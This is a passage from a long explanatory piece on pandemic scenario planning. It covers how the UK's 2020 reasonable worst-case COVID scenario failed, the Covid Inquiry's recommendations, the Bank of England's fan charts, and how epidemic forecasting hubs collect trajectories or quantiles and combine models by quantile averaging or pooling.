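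The advisers suggested a two-week "circuit breaker" of strict restrictions. One modelling group calculated that two weeks of rules like those of late May would delay the epidemic by about 28 days if infections had been growing by around 4% a day. If infections fall for two weeks as fast as they had been rising, they take another two weeks to return to their starting level, so the epidemic ends up four weeks behind. The group's preliminary estimate was that a circuit breaker around the October school holiday could reduce the number of people infected at Christmas by 25% to 50%, depending on how well people followed the rules.

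Ministers chose milder measures, encouraging people to work from home and making pubs and restaurants close at 10pm. The *Sixty-second SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020), held on 15 October, cited survey evidence suggesting that the limit of six and working from home had reduced contacts only slightly, and that early closing had not yet had a significant effect on the average number of contacts.

On 1 October, SAGE thought infections and hospital admissions would probably exceed the scenario's planning levels within two weeks, though the excess might be small and brief if the latest measures had brought the reproduction number below 1 (*Sixtieth SAGE meeting on COVID-19*, 2020). By 8 October, both had exceeded those levels in England, and SAGE warned that continued growth could overwhelm the NHS (*Sixty-first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 8 October 2020*, 2020). SAGE did not ask its staff to work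 out how to update the scenario until that meeting, 18 days after McLean's slide.

SPI-M-O's statements show how the gap grew. The scenario had 12,000 to 13,000 infections a day from mid-September to the end of October.

| SPI-M-O's statement | Modelled infections a day in England | Comparison with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 16–18 September | Up to 38,000 | Survey estimate in line with it |
| Late September | 13,000–49,000 | Infections above it |
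| 7 October | 27,000–57,000 | Infections above it |
| 14 October | 43,000–74,000 | Infections and admissions above it, deaths level with it |
| 21 October | 53,000–90,000 | Infections, admissions and deaths above it |

The ONS survey's estimates were lower than the models' throughout. Its estimate for 2 to 8 October was 27,900 infections a day, with a range from 22,700 to 38,200. Even the bottom of that range was nearly twice the planning level, so infections were well above the plan by either measure.

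Deaths follow infections by several weeks, and they passed the planning level about three weeks after modelled infections did. Planners who waited for deaths to confirm that the scenario had failed would have lost that time and been too late to prevent the next deaths. SPI-M-O warned on 21 October that deaths would keep rising for at least two weeks even if the government imposed strong measures immediately.

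On 16 October the government published an older worst-case scenario, SPI-M-O's *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 21 May 2020* (2020). According to its web page, the Cabinet Office had not used it for planning across government, so anyone who used it to judge the government's preparations would have been looking at the wrong plan.

England's second national lockdown began on 5 November. The day before, SPI-M-O put new infections at 58,000 to 83,000 a day.

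### Why infections exceeded the plan

Most of the gap in October can be explained by infections continuing to grow at the scenario's rate after the plan required growth to stop. If infections started at 12,500 a day in mid-September and kept doubling every two weeks, as they had in the scenario up to then, they would reach 50,000 a day after four weeks, which is inside SPI-M-O's range for 14 October. The survey shows similar growth from a lower starting point. SPI-M-O reported a survey estimate of 9,600 infections a day for the week to 19 September, and the rise to 27,900 in early October means infections were doubling about every 12 days, so the modellers had the speed of the epidemic roughly right.

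This calculation does not prove that decisive action in September would have kept infections level. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* (November 2025) that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it. Nobody can test this directly. Wales did impose a circuit breaker, but Hallett found that it came too late to reduce the reproduction number significantly. In Northern Ireland, cases rose by 25% during a one-week gap between two periods of restrictions. The evidence for acting early is therefore stronger than the evidence that two weeks of restrictions would have been enough.

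The scenario was arguably also too mild, because a worst case that includes prompt and effective government action leaves out one of the most likely ways for an epidemic to get worse. But ministers had agreed to the scenario and had the power to make its main assumption true, so it was partly a statement of what they intended to do. The modellers did not specify any measures, so in mid-September nobody could say whether the limit of six was the action that the plan required. The modellers could have added a simple test, such as dropping the plan if infections were still rising at the end of September.

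The scenario was also too mild for the winter, but for a different reason. About 86,000 people died within 28 days of a positive test between July 2020 and March 2021, by the government's count, which was very close to the planned total. But hospitals had more than 39,000 COVID-19 patients at the peak in January, compared with at most 31,000 in the scenario, and the peak came more than a month earlier than planned. A planner who checked only total deaths would have thought the scenario accurate.

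The more transmissible Alpha variant, which emerged in Kent that autumn, drove much of this wave. Hallett called the arrival of such a variant "entirely foreseeable". The advisers had some reason to expect one, since SAGE's minutes of 1 October mention evidence that an earlier mutation had made the virus spread more easily. The plan could reasonably have included a scenario with a faster-spreading virus.

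A third possibility is that people mistook a planning case for an upper limit. The press certainly misread it. City AM's *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns* described the 85,000 deaths as "previously forecast", the same mistake newspapers had made in 2009. The evidence about planners is weaker. Services had matched their plans to the scenario, but the Cabinet Office had advised them to, and an official who needed one number had no higher one to use, whatever the document said about its limitations.

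Ministers had been warned that the number was wrong. In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, the health researcher Christina Pagel quotes McLean's evidence to the Inquiry: "We could see what was coming". Ministers who ignored their advisers might have ignored a second scenario too, but it could still have helped the NHS and Test and Trace, which had no power to impose restrictions and needed a plan for what would happen if ministers did not impose them.

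### What the Inquiry recommended

Before examining the events of autumn 2020, Hallett had already criticised the government's use of single scenarios in its pre-pandemic risk assessments (*Module 1 report*, 2024). These classified assessments contained two main scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while a new disease of another kind would kill 200. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which never became a pandemic.

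COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far more than one scenario assumed but fewer than the 820,000 in the influenza scenario. The influenza figure is not quite comparable, because officials had calculated it without any measures to slow the disease. With no scenario between the two, officials assumed that preparations for influenza would do for any pandemic. Hallett found that they had not adequately considered what a different disease might require, such as large-scale contact tracing.

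In the influenza scenario, the government did nothing to stop people catching the disease, while in the July 2020 scenario it acted promptly and successfully. Neither helped planners prepare for the government acting late, which is what happened. Hallett noted that the national risk assessments did not always state which protective measures they assumed, and wanted future ones to explain this more clearly.

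Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Hammond argued that it was unreasonable to plan for everything. The unit aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. This is a fair objection to writing dozens of detailed plans, but a less convincing one to changing one assumption in an existing model. The modellers could have moved the date of government action in the July scenario from September to November with little extra work.

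Hallett's third recommendation was that the four governments of the UK stop relying on single worst cases and consider a wider range of scenarios, ways of preventing or reducing each emergency, and how several risks might combine. Her second report, in November 2025, listed planning for multiple scenarios among the key lessons of the pandemic.

### What the government has changed

In January 2025, the government accepted part of the recommendation, agreeing that planning should not depend on one worst case alone (UK Government, 2025). It said that official guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios when assessing a risk, and promised to state assumptions more clearly. But it kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities, meaning those that could be useful in many kinds of emergency.

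This compromise may work for some equipment. Protective clothing, for example, can be useful in almost any outbreak, and one demanding case might be enough to decide how much to stock. But the compromise would not have fixed the plan of July 2020, because the NHS and Test and Trace were also general capabilities, and their benchmark was a case in which ministers acted on time.

By July 2025 the government had recruited outside experts to challenge the assumptions in its national risk assessment. The UK Government (2025) also planned to review its methods from late that year, to consider how to give additional scenarios more prominence. It marked two of the Inquiry's ten recommendations as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) still gave each health risk a reasonable worst-case scenario.

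The UK Government (2026) published its reply to the Inquiry's second report on 25 March 2026. It concentrated on Hallett's 19 formal recommendations, which covered subjects such as scientific advice, emergency powers and public communication. Officials passed the report's other findings to policy teams.

On the same day, the government published a new UK-wide pandemic strategy to replace its 2011 influenza strategy. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) commits the four governments to prepare for varied scenarios across five routes of transmission, including air, touch and insects. It also cites a single worst case for a respiratory pandemic, with half the population ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths if nobody takes measures against it.

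Planning for different routes of transmission should help prevent a repeat of the mistake made before 2020, when officials prepared for the wrong disease. It does much less to prevent the mistake of autumn 2020, when officials knew the disease well but were wrong about how the government would act. To avoid repeating that mistake, planners need scenarios for the same disease in which ministers act early, late or not at all. The government's promise to state assumptions more clearly is a step towards this, because a planner who can see the assumed date of a lockdown can ask what happens if it comes a month later.

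The changes are still incomplete. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress report from July, says that Scotland has finished reviewing how it assesses risks but will not have a new national assessment until late 2027. In autumn 2025, the UK held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise with a scenario deliberately unlike previous pandemics. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives winter 2026 as the date for the exercise's full findings.

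### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England came to scenarios from the opposite starting point. Since 1996 it had published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which a shaded range widens further into the future and is darkest near the middle. The Bank intended the whole fan to contain inflation in any given quarter 90 times out of 100, so it was a pointwise band. The committee that sets interest rates looked at past forecast errors, then used its own judgement to choose the width.

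The charts failed badly after the pandemic. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to rise to about 4% and then fall back. It reached 11.1%, far above the fan, in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. The Bank had years of forecast errors to learn from, but most came from a period of low and stable inflation.

The Bank then commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke advised the Bank to drop the fan charts. He found that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and added little that the Bank could not explain more directly. He recommended that the Bank publish selected alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast, to show how it might respond if the economy developed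 differently.

The Bank introduced scenarios gradually. Its November 2024 report, which still had fan charts, described three cases for how quickly the remaining pressure on prices might fade. In May 2025 it published two alternatives to its central forecast, one in which people and businesses spent less and another in which inflation lasted longer. It gave no numerical probabilities for either set.

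Scenarios suit the Bank because it controls interest rates. It can use them to explain what it would do if inflation proved stubborn, and the public can hold it to that explanation. But a pension fund deciding how much to pay for protection against inflation above 5% needs to know how likely that is. It can't get that probability from the scenarios alone, whereas it could get an estimate from a fan chart, though a poor one in 2021.

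### Scenarios without probabilities

British ministers in September 2020 were in a similar position to the Bank. They needed to know what would happen if they acted and if they did not, and a probability that they would act was of little use to them. Because the July scenario stated its assumption about mid-September, McLean could say within days that the assumption was failing and what would follow. If the modellers had instead published one wide band covering early action, late action and no action, October's infections might have stayed inside it. Ministers would then have found it harder to see that the outcome depended on them.

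Hospital managers could not impose a lockdown, so they had to allow for the chance that ministers would not impose one either. Even a 20% chance that infections in mid-October would be about four times the number planned for would have justified many precautions, but the official scenario gave managers no reason to take them.

Adding scenarios without probabilities solves only part of this problem. Suppose planners have three scenarios, in which peak demand is 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000 beds, and a missing bed is nine times as bad as an idle one. Under the bed rule, they need enough beds for the 90th percentile of peak demand. If the middle scenario has a 40% chance and the worst has a 5% chance, they need 30,000 beds. If the worst has a 15% chance instead, they need 45,000. Without the worst scenario's probability, planners can't tell whether to buy the extra 15,000 beds.

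Planners can avoid using probabilities by minimising their greatest possible regret, which is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one for the scenario that occurs. In this example they would provide 42,500 beds. The mildest scenario would leave 22,500 beds idle, and the worst would leave a shortage of 2,500, which would cost the same. The answer depends only on these two extreme scenarios. Adding a scenario with a peak of 60,000 would raise it to 56,000 beds, however unlikely that scenario is. Whoever chooses the worst case therefore decides how many beds to provide, without having to defend a probability.

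The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's risk assessment in 2021 and warned against ranking risks mainly by likelihood, because likelihood is often hard to estimate. Hallett agreed and wanted officials to give it less weight, so that they would also plan for unlikely events. By its July 2025 update, the government had begun work with the academy on a pilot to assess how much harm a range of scenarios would do and how well the country could respond to them.

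The academy was right that officials should not ignore a disaster just because it is unlikely, but they can avoid that mistake by using the cost-loss rule. Without an estimate of likelihood, they cannot choose between spending money on a pandemic that might happen once in 30 years and one that might happen once in 3,000.

Officials can also attach a probability to the wrong event. Hallett quotes a 2018 briefing for a new health secretary, which gave a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic in any year and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting the three pandemics of the 20th century, so it was the chance of any influenza pandemic, including a mild one. The briefing did not give the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the worst case, which was much lower. Multiplying 3% by 750,000 deaths therefore gives too high an average, 22,500 deaths a year.

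A rough probability is often enough to decide whether to take a precaution. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying whether the chance of needing it is 3% or 10%. Officials could publish each scenario with a broad probability range, the assumptions behind it and a date for checking them. They would need a more precise estimate only when the range included the probability below which the precaution was not worth its cost.

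## Collecting and combining whole simulated epidemics, 2022–2026

Planners who want several scenarios, each simulated by several models, need someone to make the results comparable. Since 2020, forecasting hubs have done much of this work for epidemics. A hub's organisers decide what to predict, such as weekly hospital admissions in each state, and invite independent modelling teams to predict it. The teams submit their results in a standard format, and the organisers usually combine them into a multi-model ensemble.

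The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which supplied the case forecasts that CDC stopped posting in December 2021, collected forecasts for up to four weeks ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, collected projections for 3 to 12 months ahead, usually for four scenarios at a time. In March 2022, researchers working with the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched a similar European COVID-19 Scenario Hub. The format in which the hubs collected these projections determined whether anyone could find the peaks in them.

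### Why hubs asked for quantiles

Teams in the US scenario hub described each week with 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) explains why most hubs chose this kind of format. The files are small, whereas a team that sends 100 trajectories has to supply 100 numbers for each week, about four times as many. Organisers can handle the files without special software or skills, which were scarce in the emergency, and can easily compare each week's quantiles with what happened. Teams can also take part if their models calculate quantiles directly and never simulate a whole epidemic.

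Weekly quantiles don't show which of this week's values belongs with which of next week's, so the organisers can't find the height or date of each simulated peak, a problem Juul and colleagues described in 2020. They can't calculate totals either. If the 95th percentile is 1,000 admissions in each of 20 weeks, the 95th percentile of the total is 20,000 if the same trajectories are highest every week, but probably much lower if different trajectories are highest in different weeks. The organisers also can't tell how many waves each epidemic has, because a band with two humps could come from epidemics with two waves each or from a mixture of early and late epidemics with one wave each.

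A hub can ask for separate quantiles of the peak and the total, but its organisers have to know in advance what planners will ask. If a hospital later wants to know how long demand might stay above 200 beds, the organisers must go back to every team. They can calculate the answer themselves if they already have the trajectories.

### Averaging models or pooling them

Organisers also have to choose how to combine models that disagree. Suppose one model predicts 100 to 200 admissions in the worst week of the winter and another predicts 800 to 900, with every number in each range equally likely.

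Quantile averaging, also called Vincent averaging, takes the mean of the two models' values at each quantile. If Q₁(p) and Q₂(p) are the models' values at quantile p, the combined value is

Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p)

The two models' 10th percentiles are 110 and 810, which average to a combined 10th percentile of 460. Their 90th percentiles are 190 and 890, which average to 540. The combined forecast's full range is 450 to 550, which neither model predicts.

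The linear opinion pool averages probabilities instead. If F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to x admissions or fewer, the pool's probability is

F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x)

This gives a 50% chance of 100 to 200 admissions, a 50% chance of 800 to 900, and no chance of anything between. If the organisers have trajectories, they can make a pool by putting the same number from each model into one collection.

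In this example, both methods give an average of 500 admissions, but the pool has a standard deviation of about 351 admissions, compared with 29 for the quantile average. The pool's variance is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the models disagree. The quantile average leaves out that disagreement.

If each admission needs a bed, and a missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one, the bed rule gives 540 beds under quantile averaging and 880 under the pool. If the two models are equally likely to be right, the expected cost is about 1,590 times that of one idle bed with 540 beds, and about 390 times with 880. The pool's median would not help the hospital choose, because every number from 200 to 800 has half the probability on each side.

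Many hubs take the median across models at each quantile instead of the mean. With three models, the median is the middle value, so the highest value has the same effect whether it is slightly above the others or ten times as high.

### The European comparison

The European hub replaced quantiles with trajectories in mid-2022. In its second round, teams projected the following year under four scenarios, which combined a narrow or broad autumn booster campaign with high or low vaccine effectiveness. The organisers asked for up to 100 trajectories per scenario.

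Sherratt and colleagues used these trajectories to test what the old format would have lost. They chose five sets of projections, each from three models: cases and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands, and cases in Spain. Together, the sets contained 5,920 trajectories from five models. They calculated weekly quantiles from the same trajectories so they could compare the two formats directly.

The trajectories let the researchers count waves, find the date and height of each peak, and add up whole seasons. About 10% of the trajectories had a higher total than the year before. They could not have calculated that figure from weekly quantiles. ECDC's modellers had asked about totals and peaks while the teams were preparing the projections, and the hub answered in a report that July.

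Sherratt and colleagues then combined the models in different ways. The medians were similar, but the upper extremes differed widely. In Spain, the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they drew it from all the trajectories, but 173 when they took the median of the three models' quantiles. The larger figure reflected the possibility of a severe autumn and winter, which taking the median of the quantiles had removed.

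Most of this gap comes from how the researchers combined the models, and very little from whether they used quantiles or trajectories. A linear opinion pool made from the weekly quantiles was almost identical to the one made from the trajectories. A hub that still collects quantiles could recover the wide range for Spain by changing how it combines them, but it could not recover the peaks or the number of waves. Even 1,016 is an average of weekly values over the whole projection, so it is not an estimate of the peak.

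The size of the gap is also uncertain. With about 300 trajectories for each scenario, the upper end of a 98% interval (the 99th percentile) depends on roughly the three highest. Some teams had already picked their trajectories from a larger set of runs. The researchers did not work out how many trajectories a hub needs, and they note that weekly quantiles might be more stable when there are few. They found the results hard to interpret because they had not designed the collection for this comparison.

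Spain did not have the sustained high winter incidence that some of the trajectories contained. That doesn't show the wide range was wrong, because an outcome near or above the 99th percentile should be rare. The study covered only three countries and one winter, which is too little data to tell which of the two ranges was better calibrated.

### When a pool is too wide

A wider range is not always more accurate. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue that the right way to combine models depends on why they disagree. If the models represent different ideas about how the disease works, and any of them might be true, a pool keeps each possibility. If they are imperfect estimates of the same thing and differ mostly through random error, quantile averaging lets the errors cancel out.

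A pool of well-calibrated models is well calibrated only if all their predictions are identical. Otherwise, disagreement between the models widens the pooled forecast, although each model's own forecast was already wide enough. But if the models are overconfident, as most were during the pandemic, the extra width can correct for this.

The researchers illustrate the two methods with bell curves centred on 100 and 120 cases, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Quantile averaging gives a bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5, while pooling gives a standard deviation of about 12.7. If these were peak bed numbers, a manager who needed the 90th percentile would provide about 120 beds under quantile averaging and 124 under pooling. So the choice of method makes little difference when models roughly agree, and the manager needs to ask which one was used only when the models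 disagree.

To test the methods on an epidemic, the researchers simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 with four models that assumed different transmission rates. In one version of the experiment, two models also assumed immunity wears off after about six months, while the other two assumed it lasts. The researchers then generated epidemics to stand in for real ones and scored the combined predictions against them.

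The models without fading immunity could not produce more than 1,000 total cases, because nobody could be infected twice. The models with fading immunity often produced 1,500 to 2,000. As with the two ranges of admissions, quantile averaging put much of the probability in the gap, here between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few simulated epidemics ended. The pool scored better than the quantile average against 84% of the simulated outcomes.

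For the peak, quantile averaging did slightly better, scoring better for 54% of outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affected the peak, because the highest week came in the first wave, before many people had lost their protection. The models' peaks therefore differed mainly because of their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the four models' rates, quantile averaging scored better for 71% of outcomes.

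Planners usually care about the peak, so this is a reason not to assume that they always need a pool. But the researchers drew every simulated outcome from within the range of assumptions that the models covered, and they acknowledge that real epidemics are unlikely to stay within that range. The score also penalised overprediction and underprediction equally, and a count of wins does not show how badly each method did when it lost. A hospital with high shortage costs might still prefer the pool.

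Howerton and colleagues warn that pooling forecasts when it is the wrong method can make extreme events look too likely and lead officials to take more drastic measures than they need. Averaging forecasts when that is the wrong method can leave officials unprepared. Officials can work out their decision under both methods, and if it is the same, they don't need to settle which method is right.

Organisers can also use a compromise called a trimmed pool. For each number of admissions, they take each model's probability of that number or fewer, drop the highest and lowest, and average the rest. This limits the influence of one unusual model. When the researchers added a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate, the trimmed pool predicted peaks better than the full pool in 69% of cases.

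### The record of the US Scenario Modeling Hub

The US hub adopted a trimmed pool as its main method in 2021, from its fourth round. In their evaluation of the hub, Howerton and colleagues compared 14 public rounds with what happened between February 2021 and March 2023. The pool's advantage in coverage over a typical single model was about the same for each type of outcome:

| | Typical single model, 95% intervals | Trimmed pool, 95% intervals |
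|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 40% | 79% |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Weekly deaths | 42% | 78% |

The trimmed pool also had better weighted interval scores than a full pool or the median of the models' quantiles. It ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, and no single model came first as often. But its 95% intervals still missed about four times as often as they should have.

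These figures also make the projections look more reliable than they were for planners. The evaluators wanted to test the models rather than the assumptions, so they counted only the scenarios closest to reality, and only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over. That left 31% of the scenario-weeks, and planners at the time could not have known which ones those would be.

Half of the unexpected variants took over within 16 weeks, although the average was 22. The evaluators counted a variant as having emerged once it made up more than half of the virus circulating nationally, and admissions could already be rising by then. Turning a set of scenarios into published projections took five weeks on average. The Omicron variant arrived so quickly that the hub never released its tenth round.

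After Omicron, every round the evaluators studied included scenarios with a new variant that could partly escape immunity. Adding these variants was sensible, but the test was lenient because the evaluators treated these projections as valid to the end of the period, with no data to check whether the variants that appeared had the properties the scenarios described.

The scenarios of summer 2021 covered the true transmissibility of the Delta variant, but the projections still missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed, and that people changed their behaviour when cases fell early in the summer. The scenarios did not vary either factor.

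The hub did much better with Omicron. In its note on an emergency round of 4 January 2022, included with later notes in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022), it told readers to focus on the intervals rather than the central estimates. Even in the scenarios with milder disease, the upper end of the 95% interval for weekly admissions reached 2.8 times the previous winter's peak. The projections followed the wave well over the next three months. For cases and admissions, they beat the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, even though those could use more recent data.

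The four-week forecasts were generally better, and the scenario hub's average error score for admissions was 41% higher. A hospital might use the long projections to order equipment and switch to short forecasts as winter approaches. It should not rely on the median of either to warn of a surge. The pool's median correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising. The 95th percentile identified 46%, but gave more false alarms when numbers were steady.

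### Combining the scenarios as well

A planner with four scenarios and no probabilities for them can't apply the bed rule, a problem the British planners of 2020 would have faced. In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by combining the US hub's scenarios into one forecast. They first combined the models within each scenario, then took the median of the four scenarios at each quantile.

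For the Omicron round of mid-January to early April 2022, they compared three ways of combining the models:

| Method for combining models | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the models' quantiles | 36% | 74% |
| Trimmed pool | 60% | 94% |
| Full pool | 76% | 99% |

The full pool was too wide, as can happen in theory, and the median of quantiles was too narrow. The trimmed pool was generally well calibrated over ten rounds, but both it and the median of quantiles were overconfident in the two Delta rounds of summer 2021, before the hub began reporting a full pool.

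The median suits scenarios that bracket an uncertain quantity, such as how easily a variant spreads, because the truth then probably lies somewhere in the middle. It is much less suitable for a planner worried about the worst scenario. If the 95th percentiles of the four scenarios are 100, 200, 300 and 900 admissions, the combined value is 250, and it would still be 250 if the highest were 9,000. Bay and colleagues accept that scenarios with other purposes may need a different method, such as a pool. They also suggest giving scenarios different weights, which would let planners include their own judgement of how likely each one is.

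### Peaks that vanish when models disagree about timing

Pooling projections separately for each week can still understate peaks. In July 2022, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub warned that its method might flatten the projected peaks when models put them at different times. Trimming can make the flattening much worse.

Suppose four models each predict 1,000 admissions in one month and 100 in every other month, with peaks in October, November, December and January respectively. The full pool gives a 25% chance of 1,000 admissions in each of these months, so its 90th percentile is 1,000 but its median is 100. For October, one model puts the chance of 500 admissions or fewer at 0%, and the other three put it at 100%. To make the trimmed pool, the organisers drop the lowest figure and one of the highest, which leaves two figures of 100%. The same happens in the other three peak months, so the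 trimmed pool predicts 100 admissions in every month with complete certainty, although all four models predict a peak of 1,000.

Real models give ranges that usually overlap, so a hub would rarely lose a peak this completely. Organisers can avoid the problem by finding each model's peak distribution first and then combining those, which gives a peak of 1,000 under every method. They can show the dates separately. This would have suited the US hub's last three rounds in the evaluation, when the pool was roughly right about the size of the waves but less accurate about their timing.

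Modellers had already used combined peak distributions to compare policies. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams projected an outbreak in an American county with 200 hospital beds. The median peak was about the same under two policies, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% under continued closure and 34% under a two-week intervention. Individual models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result, so an official who consulted only one team could have been too confident about either policy.

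### Reusing old trajectories as data arrive

Trajectories can stay useful after the scenarios behind them no longer match reality. Sherratt and colleagues compared each European trajectory with the cases or deaths reported since the projection began. They weighted each one by the inverse of its average error, regardless of its model or scenario, so a trajectory that had been wrong by 50 cases a week counted twice as much as one wrong by 100. They started after four weeks of data and recalculated the weights every week.

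This usually narrowed the range. Eight extra weeks of data lowered the upper end of the 98% interval for cases by 5% to 30% on average. In Spain, the weights had settled by mid-December, and the trajectories that stayed high all winter had little weight. A planner could have used this to scale back precautions without waiting for a new round from the hub.

But the reweighted forecasts were hardly more accurate. Their typical weighted interval score was 99% of the score for the unweighted ones, where a lower figure is better. Results varied by country and outcome:

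- Forecasts of cases in Belgium improved once the researchers had more than 10 weeks of data, and those of cases and deaths in the Netherlands after 17 weeks.
- Forecasts of cases in Spain were worse than the unweighted ones with up to 9 weeks of data, better after 17, and began to get worse again after 27.
- Forecasts of deaths in Belgium were worse than the unweighted ones with between 14 and 26 weeks of data.

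With all 31 weeks of data, the typical score fell to 77% of the unweighted one. This is weak evidence, because those weeks were nearly all the data available and left few or no later weeks for a fair test.

Past accuracy can also be a poor guide just before a surge. Two trajectories that are identical until November get the same weight in November, even if one triples in December. No weighting can help if none of the trajectories includes what happens next, such as the arrival of a much more transmissible variant.

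The method may be more useful for judging scenarios. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that organisers could add up the weights of each scenario's trajectories to see which assumptions are closest to reality. In September 2020, McLean did something similar for the British government by comparing a single scenario with the latest infection estimates. A hub could repeat the comparison every week for all its scenarios, though two wrong assumptions might cancel out and make a bad scenario look good.

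### What hubs collect now

Several hubs that project epidemics months ahead have made trajectories their standard format. The RSV Scenario Modeling Hub (2023), an American project on respiratory syncytial virus, required 100 trajectories from each team for the winter of 2023–24 and made quantiles optional. The organisers could calculate totals and peaks from the weekly numbers, so teams did not have to submit them separately. Each trajectory also had to match across age groups, so that admissions of babies, adults and older people in one simulated winter added up to that winter's total.

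In Europe, ECDC now runs a scenario hub called RespiCompass. For the 2024–25 influenza season, its instructions to modellers, *Influenza* (2024), required between 100 and 300 trajectories for each scenario and again made quantiles optional. RespiCompass' *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)* reports that the hub has finished a round on protecting newborns from RSV. It also summarises the 2024–25 results, in which the models projected 36% more influenza consultations among people aged 65 and over than in the previous season, with a 95% interval from 2% fewer to 92% more.

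A seasonal total like this is useful for deciding how much vaccine to buy. For hospitals, the hub could use the same trajectories to publish the peak distribution beside the total.

Hubs that forecast only a few weeks ahead have changed less. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting project, still collects quantiles of hospital admissions, but by September 2025 it also let teams submit trajectories covering the current week and the next three. Weekly quantiles lose less information over such a short period, but trajectories would still help a hospital estimate its chance of running short at any time in the four weeks.

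A hundred trajectories are too few to measure a rare event well. If the true chance of running out of beds is 5%, an estimate from a random sample of 100 trajectories could easily fall anywhere from 1% to 10%. With 300, the range is about 3% to 8%. Many teams run thousands of simulations and send only a sample, so they could calculate the peak distribution from all their runs and submit its quantiles too. The RSV hub's optional format included quantiles for the size and timing of the peak. Hubs would benefit from requiring these quantiles along with the trajectories, because organisers could then estimate extreme peaks more precisely and still answer questions they hadn't anticipated.

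### Lining up epidemics before averaging them

Some officials will still want one line that shows a typical epidemic. The average of many trajectories is a poor choice. In the earlier example, ten epidemics each peak at 100 patients in a different week, but their weekly average never rises above 20.

Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, propose moving the epidemics so that they line up in time before averaging them. Their method looks for a single curve u that minimises

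(1/J) × the sum over all J epidemics of (distance between u and epidemic j after shifting it in time)^q

The computer calculates the shifts and the curve together. The result is a kind of mean when q = 2 and a kind of median when q = 1. With q = 1, one very unusual epidemic can't pull the result arbitrarily far from the other epidemics.

The method also requires the curve to behave like an epidemic. Let E be the number of people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on, and I the number who are infectious. If exposed people become infectious at rate σ and infectious people recover or otherwise leave that group at rate γ, then

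dI/dt = σE − γI

The consensus curve has to satisfy this equation, while a week-by-week average or median of several models generally does not. Modellers can also use the fitted values of σ and γ to work out how long the exposed and infectious stages last in the typical epidemic.

Tomo and colleagues tested the method on simulations based on early estimates for COVID-19. The weekly means and medians had flattened or multiple peaks, while the consensus curves had a single peak. The researchers then applied the method to six sets of estimates from early studies of the pandemic and again obtained a single representative epidemic.

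Aligning the simulated curves by their peaks before taking the mean or median would give a better central line than the daily median, but it would not show the extremes. Suppose three of the ten epidemics peak at 300 patients and the other seven at 100. The aligned mean peaks at about 160 and the aligned median at about 100, but a hospital planning for the 90th percentile would have to prepare for 300. Alignment also removes the differences in timing, so modellers would have to publish the range of peak dates separately.

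Alignment, like quantile averaging, assumes that the models are imperfect versions of one epidemic. It could mislead readers if some models predict one wave and others two because their assumptions about immunity differ. Modellers could then sort the trajectories by number of waves, draw a typical curve for each group, and state each group's share of the trajectories.

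## Bands and probabilities for the whole forecast period, including machine-learning forecasts

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast for every week of the winter, a hospital could be unable to calculate its chance of running short of beds before spring. Weekly forecasts leave out how the weeks depend on each other, such as whether one bad week usually follows another. The trajectories that hubs now collect include this information.

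### Identical weekly forecasts, different risks

Suppose each of two weeks has a 10% chance that demand will exceed the number of beds. The risk over the whole fortnight depends on how the two weeks go together:

| Relation between the weeks | Shortage in at least one week | Shortage in both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a shortage or neither does | 10% | 10% |
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Never a shortage in both | 20% | 0% |

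The weekly forecasts are the same in every row. If postponing routine surgery is worthwhile when the risk of a shortage is above 15%, the hospital should postpone it in the second and third cases but not in the first.

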